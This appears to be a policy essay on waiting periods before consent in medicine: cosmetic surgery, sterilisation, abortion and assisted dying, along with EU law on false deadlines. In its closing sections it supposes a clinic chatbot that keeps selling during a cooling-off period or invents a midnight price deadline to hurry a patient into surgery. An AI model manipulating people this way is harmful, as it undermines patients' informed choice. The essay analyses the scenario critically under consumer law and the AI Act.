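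A patient who is too confused or in too much pain to decide on Monday may have the capacity to decide on Tuesday, so the GMC wants doctors to anticipate periods when a patient can't decide and discuss the options beforehand. Hurry alone doesn't remove capacity, and a frightened patient with an hour to decide can have full capacity and still decide badly. Doctors must presume that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't show that the patient lacks it.

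Consent is also invalid if pressure is so strong that the patient can't exercise free will, but that is a high threshold. The eye clinic's midnight price would probably not meet it, though the surgeon would still have to make sure the woman had had time to consider the risks. The GMC mentions pressure from partners, employers and insurers, and its suggested remedies include more time, a quiet place and a conversation alone with the doctor. If circumstances outside a doctor's control have seriously compromised a patient's ability to decide, the doctor should consider whether to go ahead.

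In research for the GMC's *Attitudes towards consent and decision making* (2018), people reported feeling rushed into decisions more often at GP visits than with hospital doctors.

### The emergency exception

Doctors may still need a patient's consent in an emergency, even though there is less time to discuss it. According to the GMC, they must presume that a conscious patient has capacity and ask for consent. If the patient is unconscious or otherwise lacks capacity, and doctors can't find out what the patient would want, they may treat without consent, but only as immediately necessary to save life or prevent serious deterioration. If several treatments would do that, they should choose the one that least restricts the patient's freedom, including future choices.

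A surgeon must still ask a conscious patient for consent before an urgent bowel operation. An empty slot tomorrow or a price that ends tonight does not make a clinic's procedure an emergency, even if its booking system labels the appointment as one.

A separate exception allows doctors to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage a patient's health. The Supreme Court warned that doctors may not use this exception to stop a patient from making a choice they think unwise, which is roughly what Montgomery's obstetrician had done.

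### Fixed waits before cosmetic surgery

A fixed waiting period means that the doctor, who may gain from a quick decision, does not decide how long the patient has to think. The three rules below differ in when the waiting period begins and what it delays.

| | France: cosmetic surgery | Australia: cosmetic surgery | US Medicaid: sterilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait | 15 days | Seven days, or three months for patients under 18 | 30 days |
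| It begins when | The patient receives a signed estimate | The patient has had two consultations and signed the consent form | The patient signs the consent form |
| Until it ends, nobody may | Operate or take payment, except for consultations | Book the surgery or take a deposit; for under-18s, operate | Operate at Medicaid's expense |
| Exclusions and exceptions | Reconstructive surgery; wrinkle injections | Reconstructive and gender-affirming surgery | 72 hours is enough for some premature births and emergency abdominal operations |

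France created its waiting period in a law of March 2002. Under the French Public Health Code, the surgeon must explain the risks and possible complications and provide a detailed estimate. A 15-day wait then starts, during which nobody may obtain any payment or commitment from the patient, apart from consultation fees. The code forbids any exception, even at the patient's request, so a surgeon can't get round the wait by persuading a patient to say she is in a hurry. Breaking the wait carries a fine of €30,000 under *Article L6324-2* of the code.

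The rule responded to a general concern about informed choice rather than to one notorious case. French courts had already given cosmetic surgeons stricter duties to inform their patients. In the French Ministry of Health's *Circulaire DGS/SD 2B/DHOS/O4 n° 2005-576 du 23 décembre 2005* (2005), officials wrote that people seeking this surgery needed the protection even more because they run its risks without any medical need. For the same reason, waiting does them little harm beyond impatience, since a patient who puts off a facelift has no illness that could get worse in the meantime.

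Australia began with a weaker rule. The Medical Board of Australia's *Medical Board issues guidelines on cosmetic medical and surgical procedures* (2016) announced a seven-day wait for adults before major procedures, starting that October. Under the board's *Guidelines for registered medical practitioners who perform cosmetic medical and surgical procedures*, there "should" be at least seven days between consent and the procedure.

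That did not prevent a scandal. Whistle-blowers, patients and journalists exposed troubling practices in the cosmetic surgery industry, and in November 2021 the Medical Board of Australia and Ahpra, the national regulator of health practitioners, commissioned an outside review. Its public consultation drew 595 survey responses and 249 submissions, according to Ahpra's *Independent review of the regulation of medical practitioners who perform cosmetic surgery* (2022). The regulators accepted all 16 of the review's recommendations. In the board's *Patients better protected under new cosmetic surgery reforms* (2023), its chair, Anne Tonkin, said the aim was to stop patients "being exploited".

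The Medical Board of Australia's *Guidelines for registered medical practitioners who perform cosmetic surgery and procedures* (2023) changed "should" to "must" in the rule on the seven-day wait, which now has to pass before the patient can book or pay a deposit. The research on doorstep selling suggests that people find it harder to back out once they have taken steps like these.

The change also makes some expiring offers unworkable. A clinic can't take a deposit tonight to hold a price that expires tonight, because patients can't pay a deposit until at least a week after consenting. France's ban on payment has the same effect. Neither rule requires proof that a particular deadline was false.

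Australian patients seeking cosmetic surgery now also need a referral from a doctor who is independent of the surgeon and performs no cosmetic procedures. They must have at least two consultations, one of them in person with the surgeon. A sales adviser can't conduct the first consultation, and no one can ask them to sign a consent form during it. The surgeon must screen every patient for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, and confirm consent again on the day of the operation.

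These steps may do more good than the seven-day wait, because the patient meets someone who gains nothing if the patient agrees. They took effect at the same time as the wait, so it would be unclear which had caused any later fall in complaints. A better measure would be the share of patients who sign the consent form but never book, along with what those patients say a year later about not booking.

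Patients bear much of the cost of these rules. Public health insurance in both countries excludes cosmetic surgery, and Australians may have to pay for an extra consultation, though they can have one of the two consultations by video. Clinics lose some sales and have to plan further ahead.

Australia has since extended waiting periods to some non-surgical procedures. Ahpra's *Putting patients first* (2025) announced a seven-day wait between the first consultation and any non-surgical cosmetic procedure for patients under 18. The wait does not apply to adults seeking fillers, although the agency also tightened the rules on advertising.

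The woman at the eye clinic would probably fall outside both countries' rules, because they cover operations meant to change a person's appearance and she wants to see without glasses. According to *Faut-il proposer systématiquement un délai de réflexion*, a French medico-legal article, France's health code sets no explicit reflection period for other surgery.

For much planned surgery, a fixed wait might change little because patients already wait longer. *Amendement n° 2511*, a proposal by Juvin, Bazin and colleagues to lengthen the wait in France's assisted-dying bill, cites a National Academy of Medicine figure that patients have an average of about 25 days to reflect before orthopaedic surgery. But an average can hide patients who had two days, and they are the ones a minimum wait would help.

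### Thirty days before sterilisation

The United States introduced its waiting period before sterilisation in response to abuse. In 1973, staff at a federally funded clinic in Alabama arranged the sterilisation of two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who couldn't read, had marked the consent form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. In *Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), a federal court found that officials and doctors had coerced an unknown number of poor people into sterilisation by threatening their welfare benefits. Women in Los Angeles described hospital staff pressing them to sign consent forms during labour.

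US federal regulations issued in 1978 allowed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay for a sterilisation only if the patient had given written consent at least 30 days earlier. Consent expired after 180 days. The patient had to be at least 21, and staff could not obtain consent from a woman in labour. If she gave birth early, the wait could be as short as 72 hours, provided that she had signed at least 30 days before her due date.

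This rule's month-long wait addresses pressure that might outlast a shorter one. A woman threatened with the loss of her benefits may still face that threat a week later, and a month gives her more chance to find advice. But the wait works only if someone tells her that she can refuse without losing anything.

The 30-day wait can also stop a woman from being sterilised when she has wanted the operation for months. Hospitals often perform sterilisations just after a birth, when the patient is already in hospital. If she signed the consent form too late, or the hospital can't find it, she has to come back with a newborn baby, and her insurance may have ended by then. In *One-Year Follow-up of Women With Unfulfilled Postpartum Sterilization Requests* (2010), Thurman and Janecek found that about 47% of women who had asked for the operation and not received it were pregnant again within a year,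 compared with 22% of women who had not asked. Some had missed the operation for other reasons, such as a lack of operating rooms, so the wait didn't cause all of these pregnancies.

Women with private insurance do not face the federal waiting period for sterilisation, so the burden falls on the group it was meant to protect. That is a strong argument for changing the rule, but the risk of sterilisation without proper consent remains. California's state auditor reported in 2014 that consent procedures had been flawed for 39 of 144 women sterilised while in the state's prisons. A revised rule could keep the ban on consent during labour, offer independent advice early in pregnancy, and let a woman who has had that advice waive the rest of the wait.

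### Whether earlier consent works better

The case for any fixed wait would be stronger if consenting days ahead, rather than on the morning of surgery, improved patients' understanding or reduced their regret. Simply comparing the two groups can't establish this. Some patients who sign on the day have been discussing the operation for months, while others first hear of its risks just before surgery. Patients who need urgent surgery are also more likely to sign late, and they may do worse for medical reasons.

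There is clearer evidence that the length of the consent conversation matters than that the number of days before surgery does. Fink, Prochazka and colleagues (2010), in *Predictors of Comprehension during Surgical Informed Consent*, tested 575 patients at American veterans' hospitals. Patients understood most when the consent process took 15 to 30 minutes. Staff may have spent longer with patients who were already more engaged, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. Still, a clinic that made patients wait a week and then talked with them for only five minutes would be neglecting an important part of informed consent.

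Regret is a poor guide to how long patients should wait. *Regret in Surgical Decision Making* (Wilson, Ronnekleiv-Kelly and Pawlik, 2017) reviewed 73 studies and found that an average of about 14% of patients regretted their decision. But patients may regret or be pleased with a decision because of how the operation went, regardless of how carefully they made it. Cancellations are just as ambiguous, and satisfaction surveys mostly reflect how staff treated patients.

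There is therefore little evidence on the most important questions about timing. Researchers could gather better evidence by offering an earlier consent appointment to randomly chosen patients, while keeping the surgeon and the date of the operation the same. They would need to test patients' understanding before surgery, follow up everyone who cancelled, and ask how each patient used the extra days.

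### What abortion waiting periods show

The effects of compulsory waiting have been measured best for abortion, because American states introduced waiting periods at different times and researchers could compare them. Moral disagreement about abortion affects how people judge the results, but researchers can measure the effects on timing and travel without resolving it.

Supporters argue that a waiting period before an abortion lets a woman absorb information, reconsider, and escape pressure from a partner or relative. Many also want the law to protect the fetus, and regard a decision to continue the pregnancy as good in itself. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait because it thought it reasonable to expect decisions to be "more informed and deliberate if they follow some period of reflection". The court overruled *Casey* in 2022,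 when it held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. Opponents of waiting periods reply that most women have already reflected by the time they reach a clinic.

In *Attitudes and Decision Making Among Women Seeking Abortions at One U.S. Clinic*, Foster, Gould and colleagues (2012) examined the records of 5,109 women. In 87% of cases, the woman was highly confident of her decision before any counselling. The women in the remaining cases were less sure and might have valued more time. A clinic's records also can't include women who were too unsure to make an appointment.

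In 2012, Utah became the first state to require a 72-hour wait before an abortion. For *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (2016), Roberts, Turok and colleagues recruited 500 women at the required information visit and reached 309 of them three weeks later. Of those, 86% had had an abortion and 8% were no longer seeking one. Most of the others had miscarried, had turned out not to be pregnant, or were still trying to get an appointment.

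It is unclear how many of the 8% changed their minds because of the wait. Some had been undecided at the first visit, and there was no comparison group without a wait to show how many would have changed course anyway. The 191 missing women add more uncertainty, since the true share would be about 5% if none of them had given up seeking an abortion and 43% if all of them had.

The three-day wait also stretched to an average of eight days between the information visit and the abortion, because women had to find another appointment, time off work and often childcare. At least one woman passed her clinic's limit for how late in pregnancy it would perform the procedure.

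State records also show longer delays. In 2015, Tennessee began requiring a 48-hour wait and an extra trip to the clinic before an abortion. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, compared the state with others and estimated that the share of abortions in the second trimester rose by 53 to 69%. They also estimated added costs of up to $929 for some women.

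Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, distinguished abortion waiting periods that required two visits from those a woman could begin remotely. Two-visit rules increased second-trimester abortions by about 19%, reduced abortions overall by about 9%, and raised births by 1.5%. Waiting periods that required only one visit had little effect.

If time to think had caused most of the fall in abortions, the one-visit waits should have produced a similar fall. Travel and expense are therefore the more likely explanation, although counselling in person might also persuade more women than a phone call or a website. The fall is not good evidence that reflection changed many decisions, though someone who opposes abortion may welcome it whatever the cause. Time to reflect is the reason for waiting that would also apply to other kinds of surgery.

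Rules for those other operations should require a delay without adding other obstacles. A patient can start a seven-day wait by video call and spend it at home. If she must drive 200 miles twice, the rule will deter people who are sure of their decision but can't afford the travel, and anyone counting cancellations would mistake them for people who had changed their minds.

### AI in surgical consent

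AI could make a waiting period more useful. Patients often think of questions after a consultation, and a chatbot could answer them at any time during the seven or fifteen days. In the earlier inequality, this might raise the chance that delay reveals a mistake without making the delay longer.

Early research looked mainly at documents. *Large Language Model-Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker, Trang and colleagues, 2023) compared descriptions of the risks, benefits and alternatives for six operations. The chatbot's descriptions were easier to read and scored 2.2 out of 3 for completeness and accuracy, against 1.6 for the surgeons'. Models have improved greatly since then, so the quality of the text is unlikely to be the main obstacle now. But the study involved no patients making decisions, so it did not measure their understanding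 or their time to reflect.

Better documents could shorten the time patients have to decide. A clinic that can produce a clear, personalised consent form in seconds can also ask for a signature minutes later. This would look like a success in a trial that reported only readability, satisfaction and staff time saved. Researchers should also record when patients received the material, how long they had before signing, whether they asked anyone else for advice, and whether they changed their minds.

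Existing rules limit how much of the consent process a clinic can delegate. In Australia, the cosmetic surgeon must personally discuss the procedure aloud with the patient and obtain consent, so a chatbot may prepare the patient for that conversation but can't replace it. British doctors may delegate parts of the process, but only to someone who is trained and competent, and understands and agrees when to refer back to the doctor. The GMC wrote that condition with colleagues in mind, and it is hard to see how software could meet it. The doctor remains responsible for checking that the patient has had enough time.

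A chatbot controlled by the clinic could keep selling to the patient during the waiting period. It could answer a question about complications on the third day and mention on the sixth that appointments are filling up. Australia's rule would stop the patient from paying a deposit in response, but it would not keep the week free of selling. A hospital or regulator could instead offer an independent assistant that has no access to the clinic's prices or calendar and is not rewarded for bookings.

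## Waiting periods before assisted death

In an assisted death, a doctor or other practitioner provides drugs to end the life of a patient who has asked to die. Most laws that allow this apply only to people who are already dying, so a patient may die during a one-week wait, which is very unlikely during the same wait for cosmetic surgery. In the American states discussed here, patients must take the drugs themselves. Canadian law also lets the practitioner give them, which happened in every death recorded under that law in 2024, according to *Lessons from Canada on assisted dying* (Simmonds, 2026).

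### What the wait is meant to show

Lawmakers want evidence that the wish to die is settled, that it is the patient's own, and that it doesn't come from a temporary crisis, such as a night of badly controlled pain. They usually require the patient to ask more than once. In Oregon, patients make two verbal requests 15 days apart and a written one in front of two witnesses, as the state health official Jeanne (2023) explained in *Opening statement*.

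A repeated request is good evidence that the wish has lasted, but weaker evidence that it is free of pressure, because pressure can last too. About 40% of the people who died under Oregon's law in 2025 were concerned about being a burden on their family or carers, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). This concern doesn't show that anyone pressed them, but it is unlikely to fade in a fortnight. A doctor who talks to the patient without her family in the room is more likely to find out whether someone is pressing her than one who just asks again later.

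### Why waiting costs more here

A patient may die during the waiting period, in the way she hoped to avoid. She may also lose the mental capacity to confirm her request, or the physical ability to take the drugs. Even if she gets through the wait, she may suffer badly during it.

David Dominie, who had the nerve disease ALS, went through Maine's 17-day wait in 2024. He could no longer speak or swallow, and his disease sped up just as the wait began. NHPR's *A choice we should have* reports that his widow, who called the 17 days "excruciating", told legislators he practised every day to make sure he would still be strong enough to give himself the drugs.

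A waiting period also delays the reassurance that approval can bring. Nugent (2026) writes in *UK End of Life Bill* that his wife's quality of life "soared" once she knew she could end her life if her cancer became unbearable, and that she eventually died naturally. Many patients who obtain lethal drugs never take them, so early approval can matter even to someone who will not use it.

All of this belongs in C, the cost of waiting, in the earlier inequality. People who think assisted death is always wrong would leave out natural deaths during the wait, because they don't regard them as a loss.

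In an invented example, 1,000 terminally ill patients ask to die, and 50 of them are in a crisis that will pass. Half of the remaining crises end every three days, and half of all the patients die of their illness within 30 days. A longer wait therefore allows more crises to pass, but more patients die of their illness before it ends.

| Length of wait | Crises that have passed, out of 50 | Patients who have died, out of 1,000 |
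|---|---|---|
| Two days | 19 | 45 |
| Seven days | 40 | 149 |
| Fifteen days | 48 | 293 |

Extending the wait from seven days to fifteen gives eight more people time to recover from a crisis, but another 144 patients die while waiting. Supporting the extension on these figures means accepting that about 17 people will die waiting for each mistaken assisted death it prevents. Some people accept this because they consider a mistaken death the worst error the system can make. Others would say that the 17 also suffer an irreversible harm.

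The balance changes for someone who isn't dying, such as a person newly paralysed in an accident. She is unlikely to die during the wait, though she may suffer throughout it, and her despair could take months to lift. A 15-day wait might be far too short for her, even if it is too long for a patient in the last stage of cancer.

### How the rules changed

Most of the recent changes have shortened the wait. The American campaign group Death with Dignity, which supports these laws, lists changes in seven states between 2019 and 2025. The table shows six of them, along with the changes in Canada and the Australian state of Victoria.

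| Place | Earlier minimum | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days | A 2019 amendment exempts patients expected to die before the 15 days are up |
| Canada, death reasonably foreseeable | 10 days | No minimum since 2021 |
| Canada, death not reasonably foreseeable | Not eligible | At least 90 days for assessment since 2021 |
| California | 15 days | 48 hours since 2022 |
| Hawaii | 20 days | Five days, under a 2023 change |
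| Washington | 15 days | Seven days, under a 2023 change |
| Colorado | 15 days | Seven days, under a 2024 change |
| Maine | 17 days | Doctors may shorten it to as few as seven days, under a 2025 change |
| Victoria | Nine days | Five days, under a 2025 amendment |

States have shortened the wait in different ways. Oregon kept its 15-day wait for most patients but exempted those who would not live that long. California shortened the wait for everyone, so its doctors don't have to predict who will die within 15 days. Maine's bill would originally have let doctors waive the whole wait, but the two chambers disagreed and settled on a minimum of seven days. Opponents in Maine argued that even a seven-day minimum removed time that disabled patients might need, particularly those who feel they are a burden.

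Oregon's legislators also considered following California. A 2025 bill would have cut the state's wait to 48 hours, according to Oregon Right to Life, which opposes assisted death. The state health authority's summary, revised in June 2026, still describes the older rule, a wait with exemptions.

Canada's 2016 assisted death law covered only people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, and normally made them wait ten days. In 2021 Parliament removed that wait and opened the system to people who were not close to death, whose assessment normally takes at least 90 days. Officials call the first group Track 1 and the second Track 2. The 90 days are mainly for assessors to examine the person's condition and possible ways to relieve it. A committee of the Parliament of Canada has noted that assessors can finish sooner if the person is about to lose the capacity to consent.

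Canada may change its rules again. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently exclude people whose only condition is a mental illness from assisted death. They would otherwise become eligible in March 2027. The bill would also allow some people to request an assisted death in advance, in provinces with suitable legislation. It was before Parliament in November 2026.

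England and Wales have no waiting rule because assisting a suicide is still a crime there. The House of Commons passed a bill to legalise assisted dying in 2025, but the bill ran out of time in the House of Lords. On 11 September 2026, MPs rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, as Pylas (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*.

Under the rejected bill, two doctors would have assessed the patient at least seven days apart, and a panel would then have reviewed the case. After the panel's approval, the patient would have waited another 14 days, or 48 hours if death was expected within a month. A group opposed to the bill calculated that a patient could have died as little as nine days after first asking (*Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals*, reprinted in the Catholic Herald, 2026). Most of the reported objections in the final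 debate were about other matters, including coercion, disability and mental illness. In *Comment* (2026), the health law professor Mullock expects the debate to continue.

### Deaths during the wait

The main evidence for shortening these waits was the number of people who died during them. Supporters of California's change testified that about 30% of patients had died during the old 15-day wait. NHPR reports that between the introduction of Maine's law in 2019 and its amendment in 2025, nine people died before completing the 17-day wait.

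Official statistics can't confirm either figure, because they leave out most of the people concerned. The California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026) counts people as starting the process only after they have made two verbal requests at least 48 hours apart, so it omits anyone who died between the two. Maine Department of Health and Human Services' *The Maine Death with Dignity Act Statistical Report* (2026) likewise covers only patients who made a written request, so it is also unclear what share of Maine's patients the nine deaths represent.

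California's data show that patients use the shorter wait. Of the 1,739 people who completed their requests and received a prescription in 2025, 1,434 (82.5%) had waited less than 15 days between the two requests. The old rule would have made them wait longer, and some would have died in the meantime, but the data can't show how many. The other 305 waited 15 days or more although the law no longer required it.

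Even an accurate count of deaths during a wait would overstate how many people the wait prevented from having an assisted death, because some patients ask so late that they would die before two doctors could see them under any rule. Canada offers a rough comparison, since more than 95% of its assisted deaths in 2024 were on Track 1, which has no compulsory wait. That year, 4,017 people who had requested an assisted death died before they could receive it, according to The Canadian Press' *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (2026). Another 16,499 had an assisted death, 1,327 were ineligible and 692 withdrew, so about 18% of the 22,535 requests ended with the person dying first.

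If something similar was true in California, many of the 30% might have died before receiving the drugs even without the 15-day rule. But the two systems differ too much to subtract one figure from the other. For example, Canadians may request assisted death at a different stage of their illness or wait longer for an assessor.

Some patients who die during a waiting period would not have taken the drugs even if they had received them. In Maine, 91 of the patients in the 2025 report had died by February 2026. Of these, 66 had taken the drugs, 23 had died of their illness, and two cases were unknown. If the nine people who died during the wait had behaved like this group, two or three of them would never have taken the drugs, though they would still have lost the reassurance of having them.

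Statistics on deaths understate the harm the wait did. They leave out patients like David Dominie, who survived the wait but suffered through it, people who didn't apply because they expected to die first, and people who applied earlier than they wanted to, to get the waiting over with.

### Withdrawn requests

Supporters of waiting periods can point to people who change their minds. In 2024, 692 Canadians withdrew their requests, about 3% of all requests, and The Canadian Press lists 68 people who changed their minds immediately before the procedure.

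Some of these people may have withdrawn because a crisis passed. Others may have found better pain relief, given in to relatives who objected, or decided to wait for a grandchild's birth and ask again. A withdrawal alone doesn't show whether the request or the withdrawal was a mistake. It also doesn't show that a compulsory wait was necessary, since most Canadian patients can withdraw without one.

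A low rate of withdrawal is just as hard to interpret. It might mean that nearly everyone who asks has a settled wish. Mark Wrona, a palliative care doctor who prescribes the drugs in Maine, told NHPR that most of his patients had been thinking about it "for a very long time". It might also mean that some patients die before they have had time to reconsider. Researchers can measure regret after surgery, however imperfectly, but in studies of assisted death they can interview only the people who did not go ahead, so they cannot learn whether those who died would have reconsidered with more time.

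In the American states, patients can still reconsider after the compulsory wait, because they decide when to take the drugs. In Maine, those who took them died an average of 22 days after the prescription was written. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in Oregon in 2025, 100 had died of other causes without taking the drugs by the following January, and officials didn't yet know what 179 others had done. A 48-hour wait in California may therefore leave more time to reconsider than the same wait would in Canada, where a practitioner usually gives the drugs at an agreed time.

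To measure the effect of a waiting period, a health department would need to register every first request, including those from people who never make a second. It could then compare similar patients before and after a change in the waiting period, counting how many died, lost the capacity to decide, withdrew or asked again. Interviews with people who withdrew would help show how many had been in a passing crisis. The results would still not settle how to weigh a mistaken death against a death that came before the patient could choose.

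### Same-day and next-day deaths in Ontario

Ontario has no minimum wait for Track 1 deaths. In 2023, 65 people there had an assisted death on the day they requested it and another 154 on the day after, together 4.8% of the province's Track 1 deaths. These figures are from a report by the Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Death Review Committee, which advises Ontario's chief coroner. *Woman killed by euthanasia wanted palliative care* (Schadenberg, 2026) quotes the report at length. Schadenberg runs a campaign against euthanasia, and his commentary makes stronger claims than the passages he quotes.

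The case of "Mrs B" has drawn the most attention. She was in her 80s, was declining after heart surgery, and had gone home with palliative care. She reportedly told her family she wanted an assisted death, and the report says her spouse contacted a referral service the same day. When an assessor visited the next day, she said she wanted to withdraw the request because of her personal and religious values. She preferred care in a hospice and sedation to relieve her symptoms.

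The next morning she went to a hospital emergency department, where staff noted that her spouse had burnout. They found her stable and sent her home. Her palliative care doctor applied for a hospice place because of the situation at home, but the hospice refused because she did not meet its end-of-life criteria.

Later that day, her spouse asked the provincial service for an urgent assessment. A different assessor found her eligible. The first assessor raised concerns about the urgency, the sudden change in her goals and the possibility that her spouse's burnout was influencing her, and asked to see her again the next day. The practitioner who was to provide the assisted death refused this request because they judged that the case could not wait. A third assessor approved the request for assisted death by video, and Mrs B died that evening.

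Schadenberg describes this as a killing without effective consent. The report does not establish that, because two assessors concluded that she met the criteria, which include a voluntary request, but it gives strong reasons to doubt her consent. According to Wakerell-Cruz's *Against her will*, she had rejected an assisted death the day before, and her spouse was present at the assessments. The quoted account does not explain why a patient whom the hospital had just found stable could not wait one more day.

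The committee members disagreed about the cases they reviewed. Some worried that an assisted death had been easier to arrange for Mrs B than the care she had asked for. Coelho (2025), a family doctor on the committee and a critic of Canada's system, argues that hospice and palliative teams should have returned urgently. She also points out that same-day and next-day deaths were most common in western Ontario, which might mean some local practitioners are quick to approve them. Differences in patients or in the supply of palliative care could also explain this.

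Another of the report's cases shows how the fear of losing capacity can lead to haste. "Mr C", who had advanced cancer, had expressed interest in an assisted death before he became delirious. According to Coelho, the team treating him confirmed that he no longer had capacity. A MAID practitioner then withheld his sedation, tried to rouse him, and took his nods, blinks and a mouthed "yes" as consent. A fixed wait would have ruled out an assisted death for him, whether or not he wanted one. An earlier conversation might have established what he wanted while he still had capacity.

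These cases can't show how often such problems occur, because Ontario's coroner reviews every reported assisted death but the committee examines only a few that raise difficult questions. The committee stressed in a related report, *Navigating Vulnerability in Non-Reasonably Foreseeable Natural Deaths* (Ontario Office of the Chief Coroner, 2024), that its cases were not representative of most assisted deaths. Many of the 219 quick deaths may have been of people who had discussed the decision for months and made a formal request only when their condition suddenly worsened. The reviews also take place after the death, so they can protect only later patients.

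Criticism has continued. In October 2026, The Christian Institute's *Canadian euthanasia regime guilty of ‘rushing people to their deaths’* reported a warning that too many people were dying "without the opportunity for careful reflection". The institute campaigns against assisted death, but the warning came from medics who had helped to set up the Canadian system.

### Fixed waits, waivers and repeated assessment

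One way to compare the rules is to apply them to Mrs B and to an imaginary patient who has five days to live and a long-settled wish for assisted death.

| Rule | Patient with five days to live | Mrs B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait of 15 days | Dies before it ends | Has 15 days to find other care or reconsider |
| Fixed wait of 48 hours | Can have an assisted death | Has two days, if the wait restarts after she withdraws |
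| 15 days, which a doctor may waive if death is near | Can have one if the doctor predicts the death correctly | Has 15 days, unless a doctor judges that she is about to die |
| 17 days, which a doctor may shorten to seven | Dies before it ends | Has at least seven days |
| Repeated assessment with no minimum | Can have one if two assessors are available | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

A fixed wait is the only one of these rules that works the same way when the doctor is careless or the family insistent, but it treats someone who has been certain for a year like someone who first considered assisted death yesterday. When the wait starts also matters. Mrs B withdrew her request after her family first contacted the service, yet she died about two days after that contact. A 48-hour wait starting at first contact might hardly have delayed her death.

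A waiver helps patients who would die during the wait, but it relies on predicting how long they will live. In the September debate, Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, said he was wrong as often as he was right about whether someone had six months to live. In Oregon, 24 of the 400 people who died under the law in 2025 had lived more than six months after receiving their prescription. Doctors may be better at recognising the last two weeks of life, but a wrong prediction can deny the waiver to someone who dies before the wait ends, or remove the wait for someone who would have lived through it.

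Waivers can also become common. Oregon Right to Life notes that the share of patients exempted from the state's wait rose from 20% in 2020 to 29% in 2024, and it reached 30% in 2025. The group sees this as weakening the safeguard. The rise could equally mean that more doctors have learned about the exemption, or that more patients are asking late. The median time between the first request and death was 24 days in 2025, compared with 39 days for the years up to 2023. At least one person in 2025 died on the day of the first request.

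Repeated assessment avoids both the arbitrary number and the prediction, and two good interviews can reveal more than two weeks without contact. But the quality of the interviews then matters more. *What Ontario MAID Death Review Committee Reports Tell Us* (Lemmens, 2025), written by a member of the committee, describes some capacity evaluations as "minimalistic" and calls for stricter criteria, independent review and closer professional oversight. Additional assessments don't help if the person arranging them can replace an assessor who has doubts. In Mrs B's case, the assessor who had heard her withdraw her request could not get a delay of even one day.

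One remedy would be to let any assessor with a specific concern impose a short delay, perhaps 24 hours, unless an independent doctor confirms that the patient would die or lose capacity first. That would have given Mrs B's first assessor a chance to see her again. It would add no delay when the assessors agree, so a few doubtful requests would not make every dying patient wait.

Canada has dealt with the fear of losing capacity in another way, by letting some Track 1 patients sign a waiver of final consent. Someone who has been approved and has a date can then receive an assisted death even if they lose capacity beforehand, so they don't have to choose an earlier date to be safe. But the patient may no longer be able to say whether they still want to die. Coelho describes a man with Alzheimer's disease who had signed such a waiver. On the day, he did not recognise the practitioner, who ended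 his life without trying to talk to him. Bill C-41's advance requests would raise the same problem over what could be a much longer interval.

For people close to death, the evidence favours a short minimum wait, with a narrow exception, over a long wait for everyone, though it doesn't show how many days the minimum should be. A longer wait is easier to defend for people who are not dying. In both groups, someone has to use the waiting period to help the patient. Another week would have helped Mrs B only if someone had arranged a hospice place, more help at home or a conversation without her spouse in the room.

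## What the law says about urgency created by AI

A waiting period protects people without anyone having to prove that a deadline was false. Consumer law instead bans false deadlines. Europe's ban was in place before the chatbots that can now give consumers false deadlines.

### The European ban on false deadlines

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. The ban covers services, so a clinic may not falsely claim that a price ends at midnight, even though the EU's right of withdrawal excludes healthcare. This practice is unfair in all circumstances under the directive, so a regulator doesn't have to show that any patient believed the claim or lost money.

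The directive separately bans false information that is likely to change an average consumer's decision, regardless of intention. This matters if the clinic's AI assistant invented the deadline, because the clinic might then rely on the words "in order to" and argue that the assistant made a mistake and nobody meant to hurry anyone. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation to match, and the company billed him for extra days. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice, even though it was a single mistake affecting one person. A chatbot giving one patient a false date looks much the same.

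Courts and authorities can also require a business to produce evidence for its factual claims, so the clinic might have to show that its price rose, but only after somebody complains or reads the transcripts.

Article 25 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, but its scope is limited. It covers services such as marketplaces and social networks, not a clinic's own website, and it excludes anything the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (SVR Verbraucherfragen, 2026), a policy brief from Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, says it is unclear which cases remain.

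### Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies beyond dealings between sellers and consumers. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose the AI assistant at a French eye clinic invents a midnight deadline, and a woman books laser surgery and has it the next morning. The ban applies only if the case meets all of its conditions.

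The assistant must have used a subliminal technique or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. This is easy to show if the clinic told it to invent deadlines, but harder if the assistant learned to mention deadlines because conversations with deadlines led to bookings. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, but they do not bind the courts. A deadline that the assistant made up once, by chance, might not count as a technique.

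The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting her behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, the regulator doesn't need to prove what the clinic intended. But if only €50 depended on meeting the midnight deadline, the clinic could argue that the false deadline hardly affected her judgement.

She must then have taken a decision she would not otherwise have taken. A woman who had been planning the operation for two years might have booked anyway. The effect on one patient is hard to prove, but the clinic's records might show that bookings jumped when the assistant started mentioning deadlines.

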